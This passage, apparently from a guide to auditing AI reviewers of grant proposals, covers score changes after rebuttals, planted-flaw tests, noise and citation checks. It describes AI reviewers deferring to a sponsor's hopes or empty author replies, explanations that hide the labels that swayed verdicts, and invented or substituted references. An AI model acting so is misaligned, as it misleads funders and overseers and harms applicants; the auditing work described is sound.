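Human reviewers also raise their scores after rebuttal far more often than they lower them. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) covers 46,353 reviews from ICLR 2025. After authors replied, 10,728 scores rose, 640 fell and 34,985 stayed the same, and the average rose from 4.78 to 5.15. Authors had taken part in the discussion of 96% of the reviews whose scores rose, but only 66% of those whose scores stayed the same. Authors with strong answers may have been more willing to reply, or reviewers may have rewarded authors simply for replying.

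*Paper Copilot* (2025) adds that many of the score increases at that conference went to borderline and middling papers, and that replies mainly affected the overall rating, not the separate scores for qualities such as soundness. An auditor can look for reviewers that raise the overall score but none of the scores for individual criteria. Such a reviewer should be able to point to something else that improved.

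In the invented log, 70 scores rose by an average of 1.6 points and 10 fell by an average of 1.2, so the average change was (70 × 1.6 − 10 × 1.2) ÷ 200, or +0.5. Of the scores that changed, 88% went up, compared with 94% for human reviewers at ICLR. The AI reviewer was less one-sided, so the direction of changes is weak evidence by itself. It is much stronger when the auditor looks only at changes after empty replies, where 35 scores rose and 1 fell, because a provisional low score should not rise while the question behind it is still unanswered.

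He and colleagues' own measure, the Martingale Score, instead measures how the changes vary with the first score. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes, with the first score on the horizontal axis. A positive slope means that high first scores tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. They report that it was widespread, including when models predicted whether ICLR would accept a paper. The models reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves, so they had no author to please.

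| First score | Records | Average change after the reply stage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | +1.30 |
| 5 | 50 | +0.58 |
| 6 | 80 | +0.70 |
| 7 | 40 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 10 | −0.90 |

In the invented log the slope is −0.42, so a first score one point higher goes with a change about 0.4 points lower. Chance errors in the first scores would produce such a slope, but they wouldn't raise the average of all 200 scores. The slope can't replace the average, because if every score rose by half a point, the slope would be zero.

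### Reasons that would fit any proposal

A reviewer that hardly looks at the proposals may give much the same reasons for all of them. Software can measure how similar the reviews of unrelated proposals are, as Baumann and colleagues did for conference papers. An auditor without such software can use a matching test. Someone removes the names and subject words from a review, and a reader tries to pick the proposal it belongs to out of five. The result is

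correct matches ÷ reviews tried,

and guessing gives 20%.

Suppose the auditor tries this with the log's 30 rejections and 30 randomly chosen approvals. The reader matches 24 of the rejections (80%) but only 12 of the approvals (40%), which suggests that the reviewer writes specific criticism but generic praise.

Stock praise doesn't prove careless approval, because a reviewer may have little to say about a sound plan beyond that it is clear and feasible. Forms with fixed headings also make reviews more alike, and twenty applications for falls studies may well share the same weakness. The test is most useful for comparing two reviewers of the same proposals.

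*PRISM* (2026) measures reviews on several dimensions, including novelty and how well they set priorities, and compares the results for accepted and rejected papers. Only the human reviews differed in a way that predicted the decision. The AI reviews matched or exceeded the human ones on some dimensions, but the AI reviewers applied nearly the same standard to every paper. The comparison favours people, as it did in Baumann and colleagues' study.

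### The spread of scores

The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean, is about 1.0 for the first scores in the log and 0.9 for the final ones. Three quarters of the final scores are a 6 or a 7, so the reviewer narrowly passes most proposals with nearly the same score.

A narrow spread of scores can result from rubber-stamping, but also from a foundation screening applications first and sending its reviewers only good ones. The reviewer may also rank proposals well within a small range. The three models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested could tell accepted papers from rejected ones, but used less of the scale than human reviewers did.

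If the log covers several models, the auditor should calculate the spread of scores for each separately. If one model always gives a 4 and another always gives an 8, their combined scores will have a wide spread even though neither model distinguishes between proposals. Identical instructions don't guarantee similar scores. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* reports an average correlation of only 0.48 between three models given the same prompt.

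### Whose view the final verdict follows

When everyone agrees from the start, nobody can tell who influenced whom. The auditor therefore selects the records in which two parties disagreed and calculates

final verdicts on one party's side ÷ all records in which the two disagreed.

After the reply stage in the log, both colleagues opposed the reviewer's verdict in 28 cases. In 20 of them the colleagues wanted to approve, and the reviewer gave in 17 times (85%). In the other 8 they wanted to reject, and it gave in twice (25%). The reviewer seems to follow the majority mainly when the majority wants to approve, although 8 cases are too few to be sure. The combined figure of 19 out of 28 hides this difference.

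The colleagues may also have been right. An auditor should read the 17 reversals and check whether the colleagues answered the objection in their reviews or just didn't mention it. Yao et al.'s disagreement collapse rate would settle this, but calculating it requires knowing the correct verdicts.

The author may have the most influence. Balietti and colleagues studied 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, a voting platform for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). By default, Snapshot displays the proposal's author, everyone's votes and the running tally while voting is open. Options the author had voted for received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than otherwise similar options.

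Some of that advantage is the author's own vote. In the proposals where Balietti and colleagues could separate the author's vote from the others, the advantage fell from 45.6 to 29.7 points when they left out the author's voting power. The rest may come from deference, a bandwagon effect, or authors who test an idea in the forum first and propose only what members already want. Balietti and colleagues don't claim that the author's vote caused the support, and an auditor of AI reviewers should be equally careful with such a figure.

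### When the stated reasons leave out the cause

Counting conflicts and matching reviews to proposals both rely on the reviewers' written reasons. Those reasons can omit what influenced the verdict, as the judges' explanations did in *The Judge Who Never Admits*.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The models chose one text from each pair, after seeing labels that stated when each text was written or who wrote it. On the questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time.

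In their explanations, the models wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness and never mentioned a label, so a reader would have had no hint that the labels influenced the verdicts. The prompt had asked for only a brief explanation, which may have left little room for anything else. The 30-point difference also does not count every verdict that changed, because it is the gap between two overall rates, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

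In the falls study, a reviewer swayed by the leader's thirty years of experience might write only that the design is clear and feasible. Searching the reviews for flattering remarks about applicants would miss this influence. It is safer to measure reversals made without evidence, score changes and whose view prevailed, because these depend on the verdicts and their order.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to make the reasons more dependable. Their judges were five small open-weight models that compared two summaries of a document. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases of equal quality written by the same model. In their procedure, a judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. The system then locks the notes, and the judge must score from them alone.

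The researchers showed the judges false labels for the summaries and then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76–85% of cases, while judges with locked notes changed theirs in 5–22%. This difference may overstate the improvement, because judges with locked notes also called the summaries a tie far more often, and a judge that has declared a tie has less reason to change its verdict when the labels change. The researchers give no confidence intervals.

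They also report that explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same, with distances of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances are hard to accept at face value because, by their formula, anything above 0.5 means that two texts are less alike than unrelated texts typically are, and these texts explain the same comparison. Locked notes are still worth having because an auditor can check a quoted passage against the proposal, whatever led to the verdict.

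### What the system has to log

None of these measures works unless the system records the necessary data during the review. To track reversals and score changes, it must keep the score from before and after every reply. *From peer review nuances to best practices* warns that some review datasets contain only the score given after the reply. Anyone who pairs that score with the original review is matching the text to a verdict the reviewer had not reached when writing it. In a test of how well models could predict scores from reviews, this mistake inflated the results and changed which model ranked first.

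The log should also record when an author could have replied but didn't, and whether the reviewer's instructions called for a provisional score at the start. Otherwise an auditor can't rule out two of the innocent reasons for rising scores.

The log should also include verdicts that the system discards. If the system runs a reviewer three times and keeps the most favourable review, the other two are the best evidence of a problem. Jansen and Verdot propose that a DAO might detect manipulation by finding evaluations far from the average and leaving them out of the total. But in a panel of lenient reviewers, the evaluation furthest from the average may come from the only reviewer that found the flaw.

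Above all, the log should include each reviewer's first verdict, given before it saw the others'. If the foundation had kept only final verdicts, its log would contain 170 approvals and 30 rejections. Nobody could tell that 25 of the approvals began as rejections that the reviewer reversed after a reply, or that 17 more came only after it saw its colleagues' verdicts. The system should store the first verdict before showing the reviewer anyone else's, because a reviewer asked later what it originally thought may give an answer that fits the majority.

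## How can planted flaws test an AI reviewer?

An auditor can see in a log that a reviewer reversed its verdict after an empty reply, but usually can't tell whether either verdict was right, because nobody knows for certain which proposals were flawed. An auditor who plants the flaws knows which proposals have them, and can directly measure how often the reviewer approves sound proposals and rejects flawed ones. This requires running the reviewer again, with the same model version and instructions that the funder uses.

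### Matched versions

The test works best with pairs of proposals that differ only in the flaw. Suppose specialists agree that the falls study is sound if half of the volunteers wait a year for the app. The auditor keeps that version and makes another without the waiting group. The applicant, topic and style are the same in both, so if the reviewer consistently approves one and rejects the other, the missing group is almost certainly the reason.

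To make the flawed version, the auditor has to edit every passage that mentions the waiting group, including those in the budget, the timetable and the statistics section. Otherwise, the reviewer may object that the budget pays for a group that doesn't exist, and never notice that the study can't answer its question. A specialist should read both versions before the test, since the "sound" one may have a serious flaw too.

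It helps to grade the flaws by severity. For the falls study, the grades might be:

- Subtle: one group reports falls in a daily diary and the other in a phone call at the end of the year.
- Clear: the volunteers choose which group to join.
- Blatant: there is no comparison group.

Planting a flaw at several levels of severity shows how bad it has to be before the reviewer objects. This also tests the reviewer's understanding, because objections should become more common as the flaw gets worse.

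Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of three grades of severity in astrophysics and machine-learning preprints. A subtle numerical error made a figure differ in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body of the paper, a clear one swapped two digits, and a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. They made three altered copies of each paper and put only four errors in each copy, one of each type, to keep the number of mistakes realistic. Nearly all the reviewers caught more errors as severity rose.

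Zubeldia and colleagues also had every reviewer read an unaltered copy of each paper, to catch reviewers that object to everything. Real papers contain mistakes, so some complaints about the unaltered copies may be correct. The team therefore checked the complaints, using code for the numerical ones and panels of AI judges for most of the others. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of error. These rates describe individual objections. A funder also needs the reviewer's verdicts on the unaltered proposals, since a mistaken objection may or may not lead to a rejection.

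The scorer has to know what the planted flaw is, but shouldn't know which version a review describes. A scorer who knows that a review is of the flawed version may give credit for a vague remark about "methodological limitations". To prevent this, the auditor can remove the verdicts, shuffle the reviews of both versions together and ask the scorer about each one, "Does this review object to the way the study makes its comparison?" If the scorer finds the objection in 40 of 60 reviews of flawed versions and in 10 of 60 reviews of sound ones, some of the 40 are probably due to luck or generous scoring.

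### Measuring the noise first

A model can give the same proposal a different score each time, because it normally generates text partly at random. An auditor who runs each version once can't tell whether a difference in scores came from the flaw or from chance, so the auditor has to measure how much the scores vary when the proposal stays the same.

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a large test of this at the University of Auckland. Zongrui Yang and his team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. The article's title is therefore wrong, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not drift. Two other OpenAI models gave the same score every time for just over 30% of papers.

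Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, because a model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would do so ten times running for only 57% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Human reviewers of the same paper often differ by more than one point, though Voss treats even a one-point change between readings as a serious failure. In practice, an auditor needs the noise to be small compared with the effect under study.

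*Style over Substance?* had six models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores for a single paper was about 0.5 points for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Suppose an auditor adds a flattering sentence to 100 papers and gets one review of each version. If the standard deviation is s, chance alone can shift the average difference by about 1.96 × s × √(2/100) in either direction, using a 95% margin. That is 0.14 points for the four steadier models and 0.34 for Gemini. A true effect of 0.25 points, the average bonus for a prestigious lab in Wang and colleagues' experiment, would be clear with the steadier models, but the auditor could easily miss it with Gemini. Averaging four reviews of each version would halve both margins.

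An auditor can also compare the effect with noise by counting changed verdicts. When Guo ran four models twice on about two dozen papers, between one and five papers switched between rejection and acceptance. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 switched 15 of 22 papers from acceptance to rejection, far more than repetition alone would. An auditor therefore has to measure the two rates again whenever the supplier changes the model.

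Averaging an AI reviewer's ratings over several runs reduces noise but not leniency. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows this with GPT-4o mini, which rated more than 200 papers from their abstracts. Averaging five ratings per paper instead of using one raised the correlation with the papers' known quality from 0.40 to 0.48. But with a pass mark of 6, agreement with the correct verdicts stayed at about 0.05, where 0 is chance, no matter how many ratings were averaged. Choosing a pass mark that rejected about the right share of papers raised agreement to 0.29, even with one rating per paper.

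A reviewer that gives the same judgement every time can still be wrong every time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a model judging which parts of a paper mattered most repeated its own judgements more consistently than human annotators repeated theirs. The paper warns that such a model may also repeat the same bias in every run.

Having the AI review 60 different flawed proposals once each is usually more informative than having it review six proposals ten times each. Both tests yield 60 verdicts, but the second provides little evidence about how the AI handles kinds of flaws that aren't in those six proposals.

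### Six grant proposals, 42 alterations

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) is the published test closest to a funder's situation. The researchers obtained six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, from one university's school of computer science. Two had won funding, one had not, and three were awaiting a decision. Because grant proposals are confidential, the researchers ran the test offline with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

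Before planting any flaws, they asked four experienced EPSRC reviewers to score and criticise sections of the proposals. The reviewers complained about unexplained acronyms, unsupported claims of timeliness, and plans whose parts didn't fit together. Thorne and colleagues used these complaints to design 42 alterations of six kinds:

- Funding: raising or lowering the budget, or removing the justification for a cost.
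- Timeline: compressing tasks unrealistically, or running past the limit in the call.
- Competency: removing key staff, or weakening the evidence of their skills.
- Alignment: making the proposal a poor match for the funder's call.
- Clarity: deleting explanations of acronyms, background facts or details of the methods.
- Impact: replacing relevant partners with irrelevant ones, or deleting expected outcomes.

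The study tested three review systems. In the single pass, the model read the whole proposal, the call for proposals and the official guidelines together, often more than 30,000 tokens (pieces of words), and wrote one review. In the section-by-section system, the model reviewed four groups of related sections separately. The third system was a panel of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, all played by the same model. Each persona wrote a review, the personas ranked one another's reviews without knowing who had written them, and a chair combined the results.

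Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each review had found the planted flaw. A review scored 1 for clearly criticizing the flaw or its direct consequence, 0.5 for a partial or ambiguous criticism, and 0 for anything else, including an approving mention of the altered passage.

Across 7,347 observations, the overall detection rate was 21.2%, so the systems missed nearly four flaws in five. The mean score was 0.29 for section-by-section review and 0.17 for both the single pass and the persona panel. The counts that Thorne and colleagues publish give these scores for each kind of flaw:

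| Flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Persona panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Funding | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Timeline | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Impact | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Competency | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Clarity | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Alignment flaws were the easiest to find, with an average of 0.41 over the three systems. They differ from the other flaws because Thorne and colleagues planted them by changing the funder's call instead of the proposal. For example, they added a requirement for cross-disciplinary work that the proposal didn't meet. They suggest that models trained on many calls can detect an unusual one. A simpler explanation may be that a call lists what a proposal must contain, so the reviewer only has to compare the two documents, whereas nothing in the file points to a missing justification or a weak team.

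Clarity flaws averaged 0.06, and no system ever flagged the changed acronyms or the missing connecting words. Thorne and colleagues think the model inferred the meaning from context without detecting the flaws. This gives some support to the conjecture that AI reviewers approve incomplete proposals because they fill in the gaps. But inferring what an abbreviation stands for is very different from filling in a missing comparison group, and a human reviewer might also let a missing "therefore" pass.

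Reading section by section clearly helped, though perhaps by less than the difference in scores. The system that did this rated proposals about 1.2 points lower than the others did on EPSRC's scale of 1 to 6. In a separate analysis of two proposals, 48% of its comments were negative, compared with 17% of the human reviewers' comments. A reviewer that makes more criticisms will identify more planted flaws by chance. The judges had instructions to ignore criticisms that would fit any proposal, which limits the problem. A better check would be to count how often the same 42 complaints appear in reviews of the unaltered proposals.

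The persona panel did poorly even though it used far more computation than the single pass. One model played all the personas, so they added no knowledge. The procedure may also have discarded good objections, because the chair was supposed to give less weight to unusual comments that had ranked poorly, and a flaw that only the methodological sceptic had found would count as one.

### How repeatable were the grant scores?

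Thorne and colleagues also measured how far each system's scores reflected the proposals and how far they reflected chance. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance between repeated reviews of the same proposal).

It is 1 if repeated reviews always agree and 0 if the scores are pure noise. Each altered version counted as a separate proposal.

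| System | Variance between proposals | Variance between repeats | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section by section | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Single pass | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Persona panel | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Differences between proposals therefore accounted for about half of the variation in the section-by-section scores and about a seventh of the variation in the single-pass scores. Repeated single-pass scores of the same proposal had a standard deviation of 0.9 points (the square root of 0.80). On a six-point scale, that's enough to move a proposal from "good" to "very good" or "weak" between readings.

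Section-by-section review did better partly because it was less noisy, but mostly because its scores differed more between proposals. Larger differences don't prove accuracy, since a system that always marked down long proposals would also separate them reliably. A standard formula for averaged scores implies that the mean of six single-pass reviews would be about as repeatable as one section-by-section review. The section-by-section system also makes several readings, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reading.

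### What the grant test leaves open

Thorne and colleagues stress that six proposals from one institution can't support strong statistical claims, and that they used only one model family. The choice of model could matter a great deal. Zubeldia and colleagues gave leading models the same one-sentence prompt, and GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of all the errors planted in astrophysics papers, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Two small open-weight models trained specially on reviews caught almost none. A larger model might well find more than 21% of the flaws in the EPSRC proposals.

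Using AI judges to decide whether a review caught a flaw is another limit. The judges saw a description of each flaw and the exact changes to the file, so they knew what to look for. They agreed fairly well with one another (0.74, where 1 is perfect). On 50 reviews that a person also judged, two of the three AI judges matched the person every time, and the third matched only moderately well. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but 50 is a small share of the more than 7,000 reviews.

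The researchers call their detection rates upper bounds because some of the alterations were stress tests, not mistakes an applicant would plausibly make. This is doubtful for the clarity flaws, where the artificial changes to acronyms went entirely unnoticed and so lowered the average. The 21.2% detection rate also doesn't measure how often reviewers rejected flawed proposals, since a review that mentions an inflated budget but still recommends funding would score 1.

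People from the same institution compared the AI reviews with expert ones by assessing 500 separate claims from both. The AI claims were largely valid and seldom contradicted the experts, but many concerned compliance, such as data governance or privacy law, whereas the experts had usually just said that the ethical arrangements were adequate. The assessors also agreed less with the models' criticisms than with their praise. A funder might get a useful checklist from such a system but would still need someone to decide whether the project is worth funding.

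### Changing only a cue

Planted flaws test whether a reviewer can find a problem. To test whether it defers to someone's wishes, the auditor keeps the proposal the same and changes a single cue, such as a sponsor's stated wish. One version of the instructions might end with "The board hopes to fund this project" and another with "The board will meet in June to discuss this project". The second version includes a neutral sentence about the board because any mention of the board could affect the scores. A third version, in which the board hopes to reject the project, would test for sycophancy in the other direction.

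The cue needs to be tested on flawed and sound proposals alike. Here are invented results for 60 pairs:

| | Neutral sentence | Board hopes to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Sound versions approved | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
| Flawed versions rejected | 42 (70%) | 24 (40%) |
| Sum of the two rates | 160% | 135% |

The cue about the board's wish lowered the reviewer's rejection rate for flawed proposals by 30 points and raised its approval rate for sound ones by only 5 points. If the auditor had tested only sound proposals, the cue would have seemed almost harmless.

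The direction of individual changes helps rule out noise. A net loss of 18 rejections could mean that 20 flawed proposals went from rejection to approval and 2 went the other way. Random variation would produce roughly equal numbers in both directions, so a split of 20 to 2 is strong evidence that the cue had an effect. A split of 30 to 12 would give the same net loss but indicate a much noisier reviewer.

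*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) uses this kind of design. Six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers with different statements about whether the authors had used AI, and each reviewer also repeated its reviews. The two most consistent reviewers changed their ratings in only 5% and 6% of repeat reviews. Among the language models, the average difference between two reviews of the same paper ranged from 0.12 to 0.81 points, so a half-point effect would exceed that difference for the most consistent model but not for the least consistent.

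The same experiment shows why the auditor's choice of proposals matters. When the papers carried a statement that their authors had used no AI, three of the reviewers rated 96% to 99% of them a weak accept or better, while another rated only 7% that highly. A favourable cue can hardly raise the first three reviewers' approval rates, however sycophantic they are, because they already approve almost everything. For such reviewers, the auditor should compare scores as well as verdicts, and include flaws serious enough to produce some rejections.

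### An empty reply and a good one

Replies call for a similar test. The auditor takes proposals that the reviewer has rejected for a planted flaw and continues each review in three ways, starting every time from the same first verdict. One continuation is a neutral request to score the proposal again. Another is a confident letter with no new evidence. The last is a letter of the same length and tone that solves the problem, for example by adding a comparison group with the money and time to run it. Suppose the reviewer had rejected 40 flawed proposals:

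| What followed the rejection | Rejections reversed |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Empty reply | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Well-founded reply | 30 of 40 (75%) |

Insistence accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points between the first two rows, and good reasons account for the further 40 points. This reviewer is too easily persuaded, but the content of a reply does affect its decisions. If the last row were also 35%, the content would make no difference. If all three rows were 5%, the reviewer would resist pressure perfectly but be useless in a process where authors can fix their mistakes.

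The auditor should also include sound proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejected. For these, the well-founded reply leaves the plan unchanged and points to the page the reviewer overlooked. Yielding to bluster helps weak applicants, but refusing to correct a misreading is also a failure because it harms good ones.

These tests only show that a cue or a reply changed the verdict. Finding out whether the reviewer could have recognised the flaw requires asking the separate neutral question about the flawed passage.

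### From two rates to the share of sound proposals

Once the auditor knows a reviewer's two rates, they can help to answer a question about real proposals: how many of those that the funder received were sound? The approval rate mixes sound proposals that the reviewer rightly approved with flawed ones that it let through. Solving the earlier formula for the approval rate gives

share of sound proposals = (approval rate − flawed-approval rate) ÷ (sound-approval rate − flawed-approval rate),

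where the flawed-approval rate is 100% minus the flaw-rejection rate. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of a funder's real proposals. In a test with planted flaws, it approves 96% of the sound versions and 45 of 60 flawed ones, or 75%. The estimated share of real proposals that are sound is (90 − 75) ÷ (96 − 75) = 15 ÷ 21, or 71%, which leaves about 29% flawed. The flawed proposals it approved would make up 24% of all its approvals.

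But 60 proposals are a small sample. If the reviewer approved 45 of them, its true flawed-approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 84% (the 95% interval). Putting those two rates into the formula gives 82% and 49% for the share of sound proposals, so flawed proposals could make up anywhere from about 13% to 48% of the approvals. A funder might accept 13% and would presumably stop using the reviewer at 48%.

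Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 96% and the 90% as exact. If the reviewer's true approval rate for sound work were 93%, the estimate would rise from 71% to 83%.

The uncertainty is so large because the lenient reviewer approves sound and flawed proposals at similar rates. The formula divides by the difference between those rates, which is only 21 points, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. A careful reviewer might approve 95% of sound proposals, 6 of 60 flawed ones and 70% of the real proposals. The formula would again estimate that 71% of the real proposals are sound, but the interval would be only 67% to 72%, with the same 60 test cases. The correction is therefore least precise for reviewers that barely distinguish sound proposals from flawed ones, even though their approval rates need the most correction.

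The formula can also produce impossible answers. If the lenient reviewer approved 98% of the real proposals, the estimated share of sound proposals would be 110%. A small excess over 100% may be due to chance, but a large one means the rates from the test don't apply to the real proposals.

### Correcting many reviewers together

Jain and colleagues extended the same idea to their experiment on programming feedback, in which 14 models wrote comments and the same 14 models judged them. They wanted to estimate what share of each writer's comments was valid without having people check them all. The formula above should hold for the approval rate of each of the 196 pairs of writer and judge. Across all the pairs, there are 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments for each writer, and two rates for each judge. They used regression to find the 42 values that come closest to reproducing the 196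 approval rates.

Approval rates alone are not enough, because lenient judges reading poor comments can produce the same rates as accurate judges reading good ones. Without any human labels, the largest error in the estimates was 15.8 percentage points. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for estimates that departed from what human labels had established about some of the writers and judges. They gave errors in the judges' flaw-rejection rates ten times the weight of errors in their sound-approval rates, because the judges' failure to reject bad comments was the main problem.

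With labels for one writer's comments, the regression matched the best voting rule. With labels for five writers, it estimated the sixth writer's share of valid comments to within 1.2 points on average. This task was easier than it sounds because five of the six writers with human labels had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. Guessing that each writer had the average share of the other five would have missed by about 2.3 points, so the regression roughly halved that error.

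A funder could treat each funding round as a "writer" and each AI reviewer as a "judge". Specialists would assess every proposal in one or two past rounds, and the funder would use the fitted rates to correct the approval figures for later rounds. The method assumes that each judge's two rates are the same for every writer, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. The assumption would fail if applicants learned to disguise a weakness that the reviewer used to catch, or if the supplier updated the model.

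Both corrections can estimate how many proposals are flawed, but not which ones. In Jain and colleagues' data, all 14 judges missed about a quarter of the invalid comments. The regression can allow for those comments in the total, but someone would still have to read the approved work to find them.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

All these calculations assume that a reviewer treats planted flaws like real ones. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted may not match naturally occurring ones, and there are reasons to expect planted flaws to be easier to catch in some ways and harder in others.

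Planted flaws may be too easy to find. An edit often contradicts something elsewhere in the document, and a model can detect a contradiction without understanding the subject. The real falls team would never have planned a comparison group, so its budget, timetable and statistics would all agree. Planted errors also tend to be specific and easy to check, such as a wrong sign or a misquoted number, whereas many weak proposals fail because the question isn't worth asking. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out significance and novelty for this reason. If a language model generates the flaws, they may also be limited to the kinds that language models generate.

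Planted flaws may also be too hard to detect or too trivial to matter. A changed acronym in an otherwise excellent proposal gives a sensible reviewer little reason to reject it. Real flaws often occur together. A team that forgets the comparison group may also have a vague outcome measure and an implausible budget, so a reviewer could reject the proposal without noticing its worst fault.

Well-known papers are a further problem because a model may have memorized the original. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of ICLR 2026 papers, and it correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. A model trained on the original paper could spot an altered number from memory, or approve a flawed copy because its training data showed that the conference accepted the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing preprints that appeared after the models' training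 data ended. Unpublished grant proposals also avoid it.

The difference between planted and real flaws could easily cause more error than sampling does. The lenient reviewer rejected 25% of the planted flaws. If it rejects only 15% of real ones, the estimated share of sound proposals falls from 71% to 45%. If it rejects 35%, the share rises to 81%.

An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by collecting some real flaws. Specialists could go through old applications and agree on, say, 30 with a serious defect, then write a corrected version of each. Any traces of editing would then be in the sound version instead of the flawed one. If the reviewer rejects about the same share of these originals as of the applications with planted flaws, the planted flaws are probably a fair substitute for real ones. This sample isn't perfect either, because it includes only defects that specialists could recognise.

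Planted flaws are more reliable for comparing reviewers than for estimating how often one will catch real flaws. If one model rejects 80% of the flawed versions and another rejects 25%, and both approve sound versions at similar rates, the first is very likely the better choice even if both would do worse on real flaws. Bad results are also easier to interpret than good ones. A reviewer that approves the version of the falls study with no comparison group in 18 of 20 runs has a problem whatever its other results, while one that rejects it every time may still miss flaws that the test didn't include.

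## How can the citations in a record be checked?

An auditor can check the references in old reviews without rerunning a model, because whether a cited work exists doesn't depend on the quality of the proposal. The auditor lists the references, looks each one up in several places, compares the details, opens the work and checks whether it supports the sentence that cites it, since each step catches errors that the others miss.

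### Listing the references

Suppose that a review of the falls study says:

> Single-group designs are standard in this field (Harlow and Venn, 2019). The Lindqvist trial also showed that volunteers drop out when they have to wait, and recent reviews agree.

Software that looks for names followed by years will find a dated citation to Harlow and Venn but miss mentions of the Lindqvist trial and "recent reviews", although all three are used as evidence. The auditor should also list these informal mentions, each with the sentence it supports. Asking the model for the full reference afterwards is risky because the model may invent one that fits the mention.

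Extraction can also garble a real reference. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested ways of reading bibliographies from PDFs. A rule-based program got the authors right in 85.6% of references, and adding a language model raised this to 98.2%. A garbled title looks like an invented one in a database search, so the auditor should compare any unmatched reference with the original text before going further.

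### Searching in several places

No database lists everything, so a reference missing from one may still be real. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 real and false references. When they gave GPT-5.1 access to three databases, the share of false references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of real ones it wrongly flagged also rose, from 41% to 48%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. They recommend flagging a reference only when every source lacks it or when a record contradicts its details.

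A general web search finds reports and websites that scholarly databases leave out, but it also finds copies of false references. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes a nonexistent survey of language models that several checkers accepted. One checker cited a web page that reproduced the survey's title and authors. The auditor needs an independent record of the work, such as a publisher's page or a library catalogue entry, because another bibliography may have copied the same mistake.

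### Comparing the details

The survey's identifier worked but led to a real paper on a different subject, a fault Ansari calls identifier hijacking. Kim and colleagues tested a program that only tried each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. It caught just 22% of the false references.

A citation's title, authors, year and identifier all have to belong to the same work. Tong and colleagues describe a reference that had the title of a real paper on molecules, but seven of its ten listed authors were not among the paper's 13. Three other checking methods accepted the reference.

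Some differences are harmless. A preprint and its published version may have different years, and "Kate" may appear elsewhere as "Katherine". Li and colleagues therefore use a middle category for references that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. GPT-5.5 could use the same category but called 174 of 271 such references hallucinated. An auditor who can only choose "real" or "fake" will make more of these mistakes.

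### Reading the work

None of these checks detects a real work cited for a claim that isn't in it. To find such a citation, the auditor should write down the claim before opening the work, then look for a passage that supports or contradicts it. If only the abstract is available, the claim remains unchecked.

Checking whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it is the hardest step to automate. Tong and colleagues' checker uses only the bibliographic entry, so it can't do this, and *HALLMARK* doesn't test for it either. Even the system by Zubeldia and colleagues that retrieved and read the cited papers caught only about half of the planted misrepresentations. An AI tool can suggest the relevant passage, but a person should read it.

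If a cited work doesn't exist, the auditor shouldn't substitute a similar one. Tong and colleagues tested this on 171 false references that they could not trace to a single real work. GPT-5.6 Luna with web search correctly reported an error and offered no replacement in only 31% of these cases. In the others, it accepted the reference or proposed a source that the evidence didn't support.

### CiteAudit

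*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a citation checker and a collection of references for testing it. The collection has a real-world part and a generated part. For the real-world part, the researchers took references from papers and public archives, and at least two people checked each one by hand. This part contains 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones.

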